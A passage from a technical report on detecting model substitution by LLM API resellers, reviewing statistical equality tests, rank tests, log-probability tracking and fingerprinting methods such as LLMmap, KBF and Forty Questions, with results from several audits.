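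The audit also included an equality test, which checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same source without identifying that source. On the testbed, it was right 88.3 percent of the time, wrongly flagging 4.67 percent of honest samples and missing 18.67 percent of deceptive ones. On the AIME questions, it rejected all 11 endpoints that LLMmap had matched to the wrong model and only one other, DeepSeek-Chat at E, whose fingerprint was 1.8 times as far from its reference as the official one. The best evidence in the audit is that two methods that work differently flagged almost the same endpoints.

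Both methods detect that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but a different model is only one possible reason. The testbed included different models, with one pair differing only in whether reasoning was on. It did not include a genuine model behind a hidden system prompt, or a substitute model that was new to LLMmap. The published error rates therefore do not cover these two setups, which resellers may use.

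At least one of the 11 matches probably identifies the wrong model. LLMmap identified H's DeepSeek-Chat endpoint as Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model from Google. But on MedQA, this endpoint missed 313 of the 341 questions that the official DeepSeek-Chat missed, and few others. Different models share far fewer errors, even when equally good. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, a study of a German medical exam, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Instant made 27 errors each and had only 16 in common. H was most likely serving something very close to DeepSeek-Chat, at least while it answered the medical questions. The fingerprint could still have been right when the auditors took it, because a reseller can change suppliers between tests.

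Four of the other mismatches involve a larger or newer model than the one the customer ordered, which would still be substitution whatever the reseller's motive. A dishonest reseller would not usually choose such a swap, because the substitute can cost more. At Google's prices, Gemini-2.5-flash cost three times as much as Gemini-2.0-flash for input and about six times as much for output. A reseller with free or stolen access might not care about the difference, and a careless one might have pointed the old name at the new model.

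About eight of the 24 endpoints remain probable substitutions after counting the two DeepSeek-Reasoner cases as tampering and allowing for doubt about the Gemma match. The true number could be higher, because the auditors chose the most trustworthy-looking offers at E and could have missed resellers who swap models only some of the time.

### GPT-5, or a model with 9 billion parameters?

The most striking mismatch is GPT-5 at A and E, where LLMmap matched both endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a 2024 open chat model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Yet they lost only 2 to 8 points on AIME 2025, or at most two or three more wrong answers on the 30-problem exam. A small chat model without extended reasoning would probably fail nearly all of the problems.

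Zhang and colleagues treat this as a substitution that a benchmark did not expose. They suggest that a swap can be harder to notice on some scientific tests and may be clearer on tasks that demand heavier reasoning or strictly correct answers. This explanation is hard to accept for AIME, which demands both. In the same audit, DeepSeek-Reasoner at A lost much of its AIME accuracy when the fingerprint pointed to the version without reasoning. If losing the reasoning lowers accuracy that clearly, replacing GPT-5 with a far smaller model should too.

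LLMmap is also unlikely to have misidentified the ordinary GPT-5. It correctly identified GPT-5 when the auditors reached it through H, so passing through a reseller does not by itself cause misidentification. The equality test also rejected both endpoints, on AIME and on GPQA. A and E returned only 38 and 36 percent of the official output volume, measured by what the tokens would have cost at OpenAI's prices.

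A stronger model missing from LLMmap's list would fit all of this. The tool always names the closest of the 60 models on its list, which included two small GLM models but none of the large ones, such as GLM 4.6, which was already popular on OpenRouter at the time of the audit. LLMmap could plausibly match a large GLM model to its small relative GLM-4-9B, and the large model could still do well on AIME. The distances are compatible with this. Neither A (20.88) nor E (23.50) was a close match, compared with 13.14 between the official GPT-5 and its own reference. A and E could also have served the genuine GPT-5 with added instructions and less reasoning, or a mixture of models.

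So the evidence that A and E were not delivering OpenAI's standard GPT-5 is fairly strong, but the evidence that they were delivering GLM-4-9B is weak. A customer who wants a refund only needs evidence that the model wasn't standard GPT-5, but a builder who wants to relabel a dataset needs to know the actual teacher model, which can't be determined from the audit.

### Why the Gemini result may not be substitution

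*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* presents the drop in MedQA scores as an example of requests going to a cheaper, inferior model, but the identity checks suggest that the model was not swapped. At all three resellers, LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash and the equality test found no difference on AIME. Zhang and colleagues call the result an anomaly and suggest it could come from wrong settings, a cut-off context window (the text a model can take in at once) or undisclosed changes to the prompt.

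The three scores are also suspiciously close, ranging from 36.6 to 37.3 percent. Separate resellers who each chose their own cheap substitute would be unlikely to get such similar results. Either they bought from the same upstream supplier, or the way the auditors sent and scored the requests affected all three equally. The auditors sent a fixed random seed to the resellers' Gemini endpoints but not to Google's. A seed should not lower a model's score by 47 points, but its presence shows that the two routes handled settings differently.

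Switching off reasoning does not seem to lower this model's accuracy enough to explain the accuracy gap. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92 percent with thinking disabled and 92 or 93 percent with it on, though the task was easy, so this is weak evidence about hard ones. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* reported larger losses, of about 8 to 14 points, when the model classified home videos of children. On the German medical exam, the model answered 91.5 percent of the questions correctly in an average of 1.6 seconds, which leaves little time for long reasoning. Reduced reasoning also fits the AIME results poorly, because accuracy there depends heavily on the thinking budget and the equality test should have detected the change.

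Cutting off a model's reasoning partway could be worse than having it do no reasoning at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used up its limit of 256 thinking tokens while still planning how to find a fact. It then declined to answer, as the prompt had told it to do when unsure. If a reseller's length limit similarly cut off the MedQA answers, many would contain no final choice, and an automatic grader would mark them wrong.

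The grading method can produce a drop this large. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) had the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash answer MedQA with a ranked list of answers. It scored about 74 percent under one way of matching the list to the answer key and 26 percent under another. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 28 percent even under the more lenient method. These results don't directly explain the audit's scores, because a ranked list is not the ordinary multiple-choice format, but they show that a medical score in the 20s or 30s is compatible with the right model.

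The raw replies would largely settle the question. Empty, cut-off or oddly formatted answers would point to a fault in delivery or grading, whereas complete answers with the wrong diagnosis would suggest a weaker model. A delivery or grading fault is more likely on the published evidence. If the resellers caused the fault, their customers still received bad data, but it came from the advertised model.

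### What the price reveals

Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns. In what they call the information premium, a reseller charges far more than the official rate and delivers a different model. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash, and LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash. In discount-substitution, the reseller charges the official rate for an expensive model and runs a cheap open one, as they believe reseller A did with GPT-5. In a resale markup, the reseller adds a small surcharge and still swaps the model. Their example is GPT-5 at reseller H, which cost 9 percent more than at OpenAI.

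Two of the examples fit poorly with the information premium, which a reseller is said to earn by delivering a cheaper model. In one, Google charged more for Gemini-2.5-flash than for the other model. In the other, LLMmap identified reseller H's GPT-5 as GPT-5, so it found no substitution. H's GPT-4o-mini would have been a better example of the markup, since it also cost 9 percent more and its fingerprint pointed to Qwen2.5-7B.

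None of the four factors tested (price, fingerprint distance, a wrong match and the use of a reasoning model) reliably predicted the loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints. Together they accounted for only 15 percent of the variation. With the three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints excluded, a wrong match was associated with a further loss of about 7.7 points, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.053$). Price still had no clear effect.

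The data are too thin to support their conclusion that customers cannot protect themselves by choosing a more expensive reseller. Most of the 24 prices lay between 0.3 and 1.1 times the official rate, so the result depends heavily on three endpoints that cost five to seven times as much. The loss in accuracy shrank by 1.4 points with each additional multiple of the official price, but the margin of error runs from a decrease of nearly 6 points to an increase of nearly 3. In November 2026 Wu and colleagues found behavioural differences at seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten that charged the official price or more. This suggests that price may be somewhat informative, though that result was not conclusive either ($p = 0.07$). A high price is no guarantee, since A charged the full official rate for its doubtful GPT-5.

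### A dataset with the wrong teacher's name

Suppose a builder had bought 100,000 answers from A in late 2025, sold as GPT-5 output. If the answers were to mathematics problems with known solutions, the builder could discard the wrong ones and keep a useful training set, but the GPT-5 label would still be false. A paper that used this set to compare students of GPT-5 with students of another model would attribute the difference to the wrong teacher, and anyone who repeated the work through OpenAI would get different data. The builder would also have checked the wrong company's terms on training with outputs.

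Suppose the builder had instead bought answers to 100,000 medical questions from a reseller, labeled as Gemini-2.5-flash output. If accuracy matched the audit's MedQA scores, about 63,000 answers would be wrong, compared with about 16,000 from Google. The answers might still have come from Gemini-2.5-flash. A fingerprint test would have passed this dataset and failed the mathematics one, although the medical answers would harm a student model far more.

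Zhang and colleagues estimated the cost of errors of this kind by assuming that experiments in 30 percent of the 187 papers, about 56, would need repeating. Their estimate was $115,000 to $140,000, most of it for researchers' time. It depends on the 30 percent figure, which was assumed rather than found, and leaves out later work that relied on the results. Errors in a dataset can spread further than a paper's conclusions, because other people can train on the dataset without learning how its maker got access to the teacher.

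A later audit cannot reliably correct the label, because it tests an endpoint on a particular day, while the rows may date from months earlier, when the reseller had another supplier. If a builder replaced "GPT-5" with "GLM-4-9B" because of a fingerprint, the new label could also be false. The builder in the first example could truthfully write only that reseller A sold these answers as GPT-5 in late 2025, and that nobody has established which model generated them.

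## Testing whether an endpoint's outputs match the official model

An auditor can test an endpoint without knowing which model is behind it, by asking whether its answers differ from the named model's by more than chance would explain. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the problem this way. For any prompt $x$, the named model gives each possible answer $y$ with probability $P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$, and the endpoint gives it with probability $P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x)$. The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is that the provider is honest:

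$$H_0:\; P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim \pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the range of prompts the auditor cares about. The alternative hypothesis is that the two distributions differ on at least some of those prompts.

Comparing single answers doesn't work, even with settings that should remove randomness. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial hosts of two small open models and asked for the most probable token at every step. The outputs never exactly matched those the researchers got by running the same models themselves.

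The auditor therefore has to compare samples, and may accuse an honest endpoint (a false positive) or pass a dishonest one (a false negative). Auditors usually fix the false positive rate in advance, often at 5 percent. The test's power is the share of dishonest endpoints it then catches. At the 5 percent level, an honest endpoint fails one test in 20, so a builder who tests it every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

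### Two samples and a shuffle

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, supplied the procedure that Zhang and colleagues later used on shadow APIs. The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the endpoint, with the same prompts and settings. The next step is to choose a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, an answer should be about as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails:

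$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

$P$ is the reference, $Q$ is the endpoint, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random pairs of answers.

Suppose a prompt allows only the answers A and B. The reference returns A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and the endpoint returns A 60 percent and B 40 percent. An exact-match kernel scores 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Two reference answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, two endpoint answers with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. The squared discrepancy is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

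Even two samples from the same model differ a little, so the auditor uses a permutation test to see how much difference to expect by chance. The auditor pools all the answers, divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes, recomputes the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a discrepancy at least as large as the original one. If each source gives ten answers, split 8 to 2 in one and 6 to 4 in the other, about 63 percent of shuffles do so, and the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, only about 0.3 percent do, and the auditor rejects it.

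Exact matching doesn't work well for longer text, because even the genuine model almost never writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues got better results from a kernel based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character where an API returns only text. They tested it by having models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per snippet. The test detected quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that makes text traceable) with a median power of 77.4 percent. It detected all swaps between different model families but was weaker between closely related models, with a power of about 75 percent for some pairs of Llama models.

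### The Llama audit of 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. The weights were public, so the team could run the reference itself. An honest host might reasonably store each weight in 32 bits or in 16, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four at Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the team did not share its results with any of the companies before publication.)

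The audit did not establish why any endpoint failed, so such a number is not a count of fake models, though people sometimes cite it as one. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the printed samples suggest a smaller change than a different model. Asked three times to continue a passage about a book, the endpoint gave the same publisher and year each time, whereas the reference varied. The genuine model would behave like this if the host used a lower temperature than the auditors requested.

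### One call per prompt

The equality test usually sends the same prompt several times, and a dishonest provider could learn to recognise that pattern. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (June 2025) sends each prompt to the endpoint once, and the prompts can be ordinary user questions. The auditor runs the genuine model locally to generate 100 answers to the same prompt, then scores all 101 answers by how predictable they are under the genuine model. At each position, the model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

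What matters is where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 others. If it scores higher than 97 of them, its percentile is 0.97. An endpoint that runs the genuine model should produce percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. With another model, they may pile up at one end, because its answers contain words that the genuine model would seldom choose. For $n$ prompts, with the percentiles sorted from smallest, $r_{(1)}$, to largest, $r_{(n)}$, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

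$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

The fraction $(i - 0.5)/n$ is where the $i$-th percentile would fall if the spread were perfectly even.

The paper compares this rank test with the equality test and with a simpler Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the same scores. The figures below are the shares of repeated trials in which each test rejected a commercial endpoint:

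| Model and host | Rank test | Equality test | KS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at Novita | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B at Hugging Face | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B at Nebius | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The rank test and the equality test mostly agree, except on Mistral. They disagreed there because Hugging Face's service dropped the space at the start of every answer, which shifted each character one place to the left and ruined the position-by-position comparison. Restoring the space lowered the equality test's rejection rate from 1.00 to 0.21.

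As a control, the experimenters ran each genuine model on a different type of graphics card. The equality test rejected Llama and Mistral in about 14 percent of these trials, although its nominal false positive rate was 5 percent. The rank test rejected Llama in 9 percent and Mistral in 6 percent.

The rank test needs only one answer per prompt, so a dataset builder whose teacher is an open-weight model could run it on rows already in the dataset. The builder would not have to assume that the endpoint still behaves as it did when it produced those rows. But the builder must have the teacher's weights, both to generate the comparison answers and to score them, so the test can't be used when the teacher is GPT, Claude or Gemini.

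### Log probabilities

Estimating a model's output distribution from sampled text takes many samples. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its top candidates for each token. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence available from software alone. Two copies of the same model should return nearly the same numbers, and a quantized copy should return slightly different ones. But the numbers also vary with the graphics card and the version of the serving software, even in a controlled setting.

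Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this noise by averaging. They repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average each candidate token's log probability within each of the two samples, take the mean absolute difference between those averages, and get a p-value by shuffling, as in the equality test. On 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, their method scored 0.915 and the equality test 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the equality test.

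Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 (23 percent) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints they could reach. Cai and colleagues reported that, in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic returned none. An auditor therefore could not use them to check Claude, one of the main models that relays resell. Developers have a reason to limit access to this data. After researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full set of output scores through an API, several providers restricted the feature that made it possible.

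Even when the developer supplies log probabilities, a reseller can leave them out or make them up. Cai and colleagues note that a provider can also return genuine values only for requests that look like an audit.

### What the tests miss

Cai and colleagues also tested whether text classifiers could distinguish the answers of four open models from those of their 8-bit versions. They trained the classifiers on 10,000 examples from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent, no better than random guessing. Earlier work had used the same approach to distinguish unrelated models about 98 percent of the time.

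Benchmarks were little better at detecting substitution. An 8-bit Llama-3 70B scored 87.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 88.4 for the original. On GPQA, the 8-bit copy scored higher than the original, 33.2 to 29.6.

The equality test's power was below 0.2 on smaller models and usually near 0.05, the rate at which it would flag an endpoint serving the official model. Its power was higher on larger models when every answer came from the 8-bit copy, but not when only a fifth did.

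These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that the same kernel had high power against 8-bit copies. The difference may come partly from how the two teams calculated p-values. Gao and colleagues drew fresh reference samples to estimate how the statistic behaves when an endpoint serves the official model, while Cai and colleagues shuffled labels, which can reduce power. But Gao and colleagues saw the same trends when they shuffled labels, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rank-test experiments support Cai and colleagues' more pessimistic result. For 8-bit copies of three small models, neither the rank test nor the equality test had an average power above 0.16 across all substitution rates on ordinary user questions. The highest average on any set of prompts was 0.25, for the rank test on mathematics problems. Both tests were much better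 at detecting 4-bit copies.

A pass is therefore weak evidence of honesty. A test with a power of 0.2 passes four out of five dishonest endpoints. The result also depends on which prompts the auditor sends. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the resold Gemini-2.5-flash passed the equality test at all three resellers on AIME mathematics problems but failed at all three on harmful requests. Reseller H's GPT-5 passed on AIME and failed on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues say that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the model faithfully.

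### Honest endpoints that fail

A failed test is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the two sets of answers differ, and the program that runs the model can cause that on its own. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on six serving programs. They kept the weights, prompts, settings and graphics card the same and always took the most probable token. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5 percent on GSM8K with the reference program but 61.9 percent with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Its answers differed on 27 percent of the questions. Most of the shifts were much smaller, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with every program. Still, people would take many gaps smaller than 16.6 points as proof of a swapped model.

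Hosts also choose undocumented settings, such as a default temperature or a penalty on repeated words. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit should therefore compare an endpoint with a set of legitimate configurations rather than a single reference. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues had used a small one that allowed for both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. Mei and colleagues allowed for 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, penalties and precisions, and a default system prompt.

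Their own method distinguishes changed settings, which tend to make all the answers more or less probable together, from a substituted model, whose answers stand out individually. The auditor scores how improbable each answer is under the named model, relative to the level expected for that model's own output. The auditor then picks a single temperature that centres the scores for the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. An endpoint fails if it produces more of these answers than the legitimate configurations do.

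The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of the 26 endpoints that the team had classed as honest. Leaving the repetition penalties out of the set raised the rate to 26.9 percent for one endpoint, run by the model's developer, which applied such a penalty. A builder who compared that endpoint with the downloaded weights at default settings would have had a fair chance of wrongly concluding that the developer was not serving the official model.

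When the thresholds were loose enough to accept every legitimate configuration, the equality test and the rank test no longer caught any endpoint that swapped a tenth of its answers. Mei and colleagues ran adapted versions of these rival methods, so others might get somewhat better results with them. But any such test has this trade-off, because each extra setting that an auditor accepts as honest makes it easier for a cheaper model to pass.

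A reseller's hidden system prompt can also make the genuine model fail, and the equality test can't separate that from a swapped model.

### When the builder has no reference

Every comparison described so far needs a trusted reference. For an open-weight teacher, the builder can download the model and run it on a large enough computer. For a proprietary teacher, the reference has to come from the developer's own service or a documented cloud channel. Zhang and colleagues had official access to all eight models they tested. *KBF* (2026), a method designed for auditing relays, likewise assumes that the auditor can query an official API as well as the suspect one.

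A builder who uses a relay to save money can usually afford to buy reference answers from the official model. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, 250 answers of 50 tokens each would cost about 31 cents, though a reasoning model would cost more. A builder whom the developer refuses to serve can't buy those answers and has no alternative to the relay.

A builder without official access could ask a colleague abroad to collect official answers, but would have to trust them to use the same model version and settings. Comparing two relays is less useful. If their answers differ, at least one is not serving the standard model, but matching answers may only mean that the relays share a supplier.

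The builder can also compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. This can show whether the teacher changed partway through 100,000 rows, though not which teacher is answering. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this that uses few tokens and needs only the text output. The method looks for short prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that even at temperature 0 it sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. The search found at least one such prompt for 78 percent of the 131 commercial endpoints it covered.

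They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog explains one of these. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Together had announced the change, so it does not count as substitution, but a builder who missed the notice would have collected data from two different teacher models under the same name.

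Some changes this method detects will be harmless, such as an update to the serving software. An endpoint that served the wrong model throughout would show no change. The method also requires access to the first token the model writes, which the API hid along with the rest of the reasoning for two reasoning models on Amazon Bedrock.

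## Identifying a model from its answers

An equality test checks whether an endpoint is serving one named model. If the answer is no, the dataset builder still doesn't know which model produced the data. To find out, an auditor has to compare the endpoint's answers with those of every model that might be behind it and look for the closest match. Researchers call the pattern of answers that makes this possible a fingerprint.

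### Asking the model what it is

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only a few models, mostly open ones, gave their own name when asked, and usually just the family name. Only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Others named a competitor's model. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3. This usually happens because the developer trained the model on text written by other models, most often OpenAI's, so a wrong name is poor evidence of substitution.

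A correct name is also weak evidence of honesty, because a reseller can use the system prompt to tell the model what to call itself. Asking can still help identify a model if the genuine one reliably gives the same wrong answer. Pasquini and colleagues got the most consistent replies from "Who created you?", and those replies depended less on the system prompt than replies to "What's your name?" did.

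### Eight questions and a library

LLMmap, the tool that Zhang and colleagues later used on shadow APIs, combines this question with others. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate questions and kept eight that worked well together. They drew on messages that mix several languages, ethical questions such as whether racism is wrong, and requests for harmful instructions, which models refuse in characteristic words.

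A text-embedding model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the lists. The team trained this network on answers from 42 models, each run under 75 combinations of system prompt, temperature and surrounding material, and tested it on separate combinations. One version of the network, which picks directly from the 42 models, was right 95.3 percent of the time after eight questions and about 90 percent after three.

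The other version produces a signature, a point in a 384-dimensional space, which the auditor matches to the nearest one in a library. It was right 91 percent of the time. This version is less accurate but easier to extend, because an auditor can add a new model by questioning it, without retraining the network. Accuracy was 81 percent for models added this way.

### Random numbers that are not random

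*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprints models from much less text. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often, Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often, and GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner made ten requests of this kind (numbers, letters, colours, cities, a coin flip) in four languages, which gave 40 sets of answers per model. Testing 165 models on OpenRouter cost $34.44.

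To compare two models, he calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each request and takes the average. For answer distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the mixture has an entropy of 0.81 bits, the two models have 0 and 1, and the divergence is 0.31.

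For a single request, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models' answers. Bruckner used the average over all 40 requests to check whether an endpoint served the advertised model. At the threshold where false alarms and missed swaps were equally common, both rates were 7.3 percent. With eight requests, they rose to 10.6 percent.

Identifying the family of a model outside the collection was much harder. When Bruckner removed each model in turn and assigned it to the family of its nearest neighbour, he got the family right 59.5 percent of the time, against 18.4 percent by chance. An auditor faces the same problem when their library lacks the model behind the endpoint.

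The host also affects the fingerprint. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that served the same model. Their median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for different models. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5 percent of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result when he says these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, since the typical distance between models is 0.463. But OpenAI's and Microsoft Azure's versions of GPT-4 were 0.392 apart, so a genuine endpoint could look suspicious even when the reference comes from a documented cloud channel.

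### Mistakes that a model repeats

*KBF* (Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint), which appeared in May 2026, identifies a model by its answers to factual questions. Most models answer easy questions alike, and a model's guesses on very obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. *KBF* uses questions between these extremes, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models give less often. An auditor might ask for the length of a minor river if the genuine model keeps giving the same figure, even if that figure is wrong.

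The auditor first has the official model propose obscure names and numbers, turns them into questions, and keeps those that it answers consistently under varied settings. The auditor then puts the whole set to the official model again and counts how often it contradicts its stored answers. The upper limit of a 99 percent confidence bound on that rate, $p_0$, is the most disagreement the auditor will attribute to chance variation. If the suspect endpoint gives $n$ usable answers and $k$ of them disagree with the stored ones, the p-value is

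$$\Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0).$$

Claude Opus 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to 4.3 percent of 681 questions. This puts $p_0$, the disagreement rate expected under the null hypothesis, at about 6.5 percent. An endpoint fails the test at the 5 percent level if its answers differ from the reference answers on roughly 8 percent of the questions or more. One audit cost 24 cents at March 2026 prices.

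The method detected all 155 swaps to a cheaper or similarly priced model among 16 endpoints, and raised no false alarms when the auditors tested each endpoint against itself. In a harder trial, the endpoints ran with role prompts, at different temperatures and sometimes with retrieved documents. The method detected all 60 swaps in that trial and raised no false alarms in 30 cases without a swap. LLMmap wrongly rejected 19 of those 30 cases, and the equality test wrongly rejected 29. In the simpler trial, LLMmap wrongly rejected 5 of the 16 unswapped endpoints.

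The KBF team had to adapt these rival tools and had an interest in the outcome. Still, its results are far from the 3 percent false alarm rate that LLMmap had on Zhang and colleagues' testbed, which is a reason to treat the 11 mismatches on shadow APIs more cautiously.

KBF cannot name a substitute model, because its questions suit only the model that the auditor expects. *KBF* reports that seven of 28 endpoints at six relay platforms failed a field test, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven failures were among the 11 Claude endpoints. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and five of the cheaper versions failed, compared with one of the more expensive ones. The sample is small, but comparing prices for the same model on the same platforms gives better evidence that price matters than comparing different models.

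### Petrichor or lavender

The method in *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) can both check a claim about which model is answering and suggest which model it is. Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions through OpenRouter, eight times each, such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few answers, so the useful evidence is a model repeatedly giving a different one, such as "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) where most give "lavender".

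To score a candidate model, Parikh adds up one term for each new answer:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} \log \frac{r_i + 0.1}{s_i + 0.1\,v_i}.$$

He then picks the model with the highest score. For the $i$-th new answer, $r_i$ is the number of times the candidate gave that answer before, and $s_i$ is the total number of earlier answers it gave to the question. The number of possible answers, $v_i$, is one more than the number of different answers seen from all the models. The added 0.1, a pseudocount, stops a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model.

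Suppose there are 10 possible answers, and model A returned "petrichor" in six of its eight samples while model B never did. The endpoint then returns "petrichor". With 0.1 added to the count for each possible answer, the probability of this reply is $(6 + 0.1)/(8 + 1) = 0.678$ under A and $0.1/9 = 0.011$ under B. The reply therefore favours A by 61 to 1, or about 4.1 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm). If A's other two samples and all eight of B's were "lavender", a reply of "lavender" would favour B by only $8.1/2.1$, or 3.9 to 1. If the endpoint returned each word once, the two replies together would still favour A by about 16 to 1.

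Accuracy rises quickly with the number of questions. Guessing at random would be right 1.1 percent of the time.

| Questions | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

The scoring method matters as much as the questions. On a subset of 66 questions, Parikh's formula identified 92 percent of models from 40 answers. Bruckner's method, which picks the model with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence, identified 65 percent, because one answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution.

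These test answers came from the same collection as the profiles, which could make the method look better than it is. But accuracy was also 98 percent when 14 of the models answered 31 questions twice on a later day. In a blind test at another host, DeepInfra, the method identified all ten models using the full set of questions.

A system prompt makes a model harder to identify. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and one that gave the model a made-up persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. With four answers to each of 31 questions, accuracy was still 94 percent with the first prompt and 91 percent with the second, compared with 100 percent without a prompt. Both prompts were a single short sentence, so a reseller's longer hidden instructions could lower accuracy further.

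### The OpenRouter audit

In October 2026, Parikh used the questions to check companies that host open models on OpenRouter. He sent his requests to one host at a time and asked each question four times, which cost $7.20 in total. Of the 96 endpoints he could score, 92 matched the model they were sold as.

The clearest exception was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers best matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94. When Parikh asked for its name and maker, two of three replies identified it as Gemma 4. The billing records were even stronger evidence, because models divide text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the host billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly as hosts of Gemma 4 did, while other Maverick hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter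 reproduced the counts, and by October 20 it no longer listed the endpoint.

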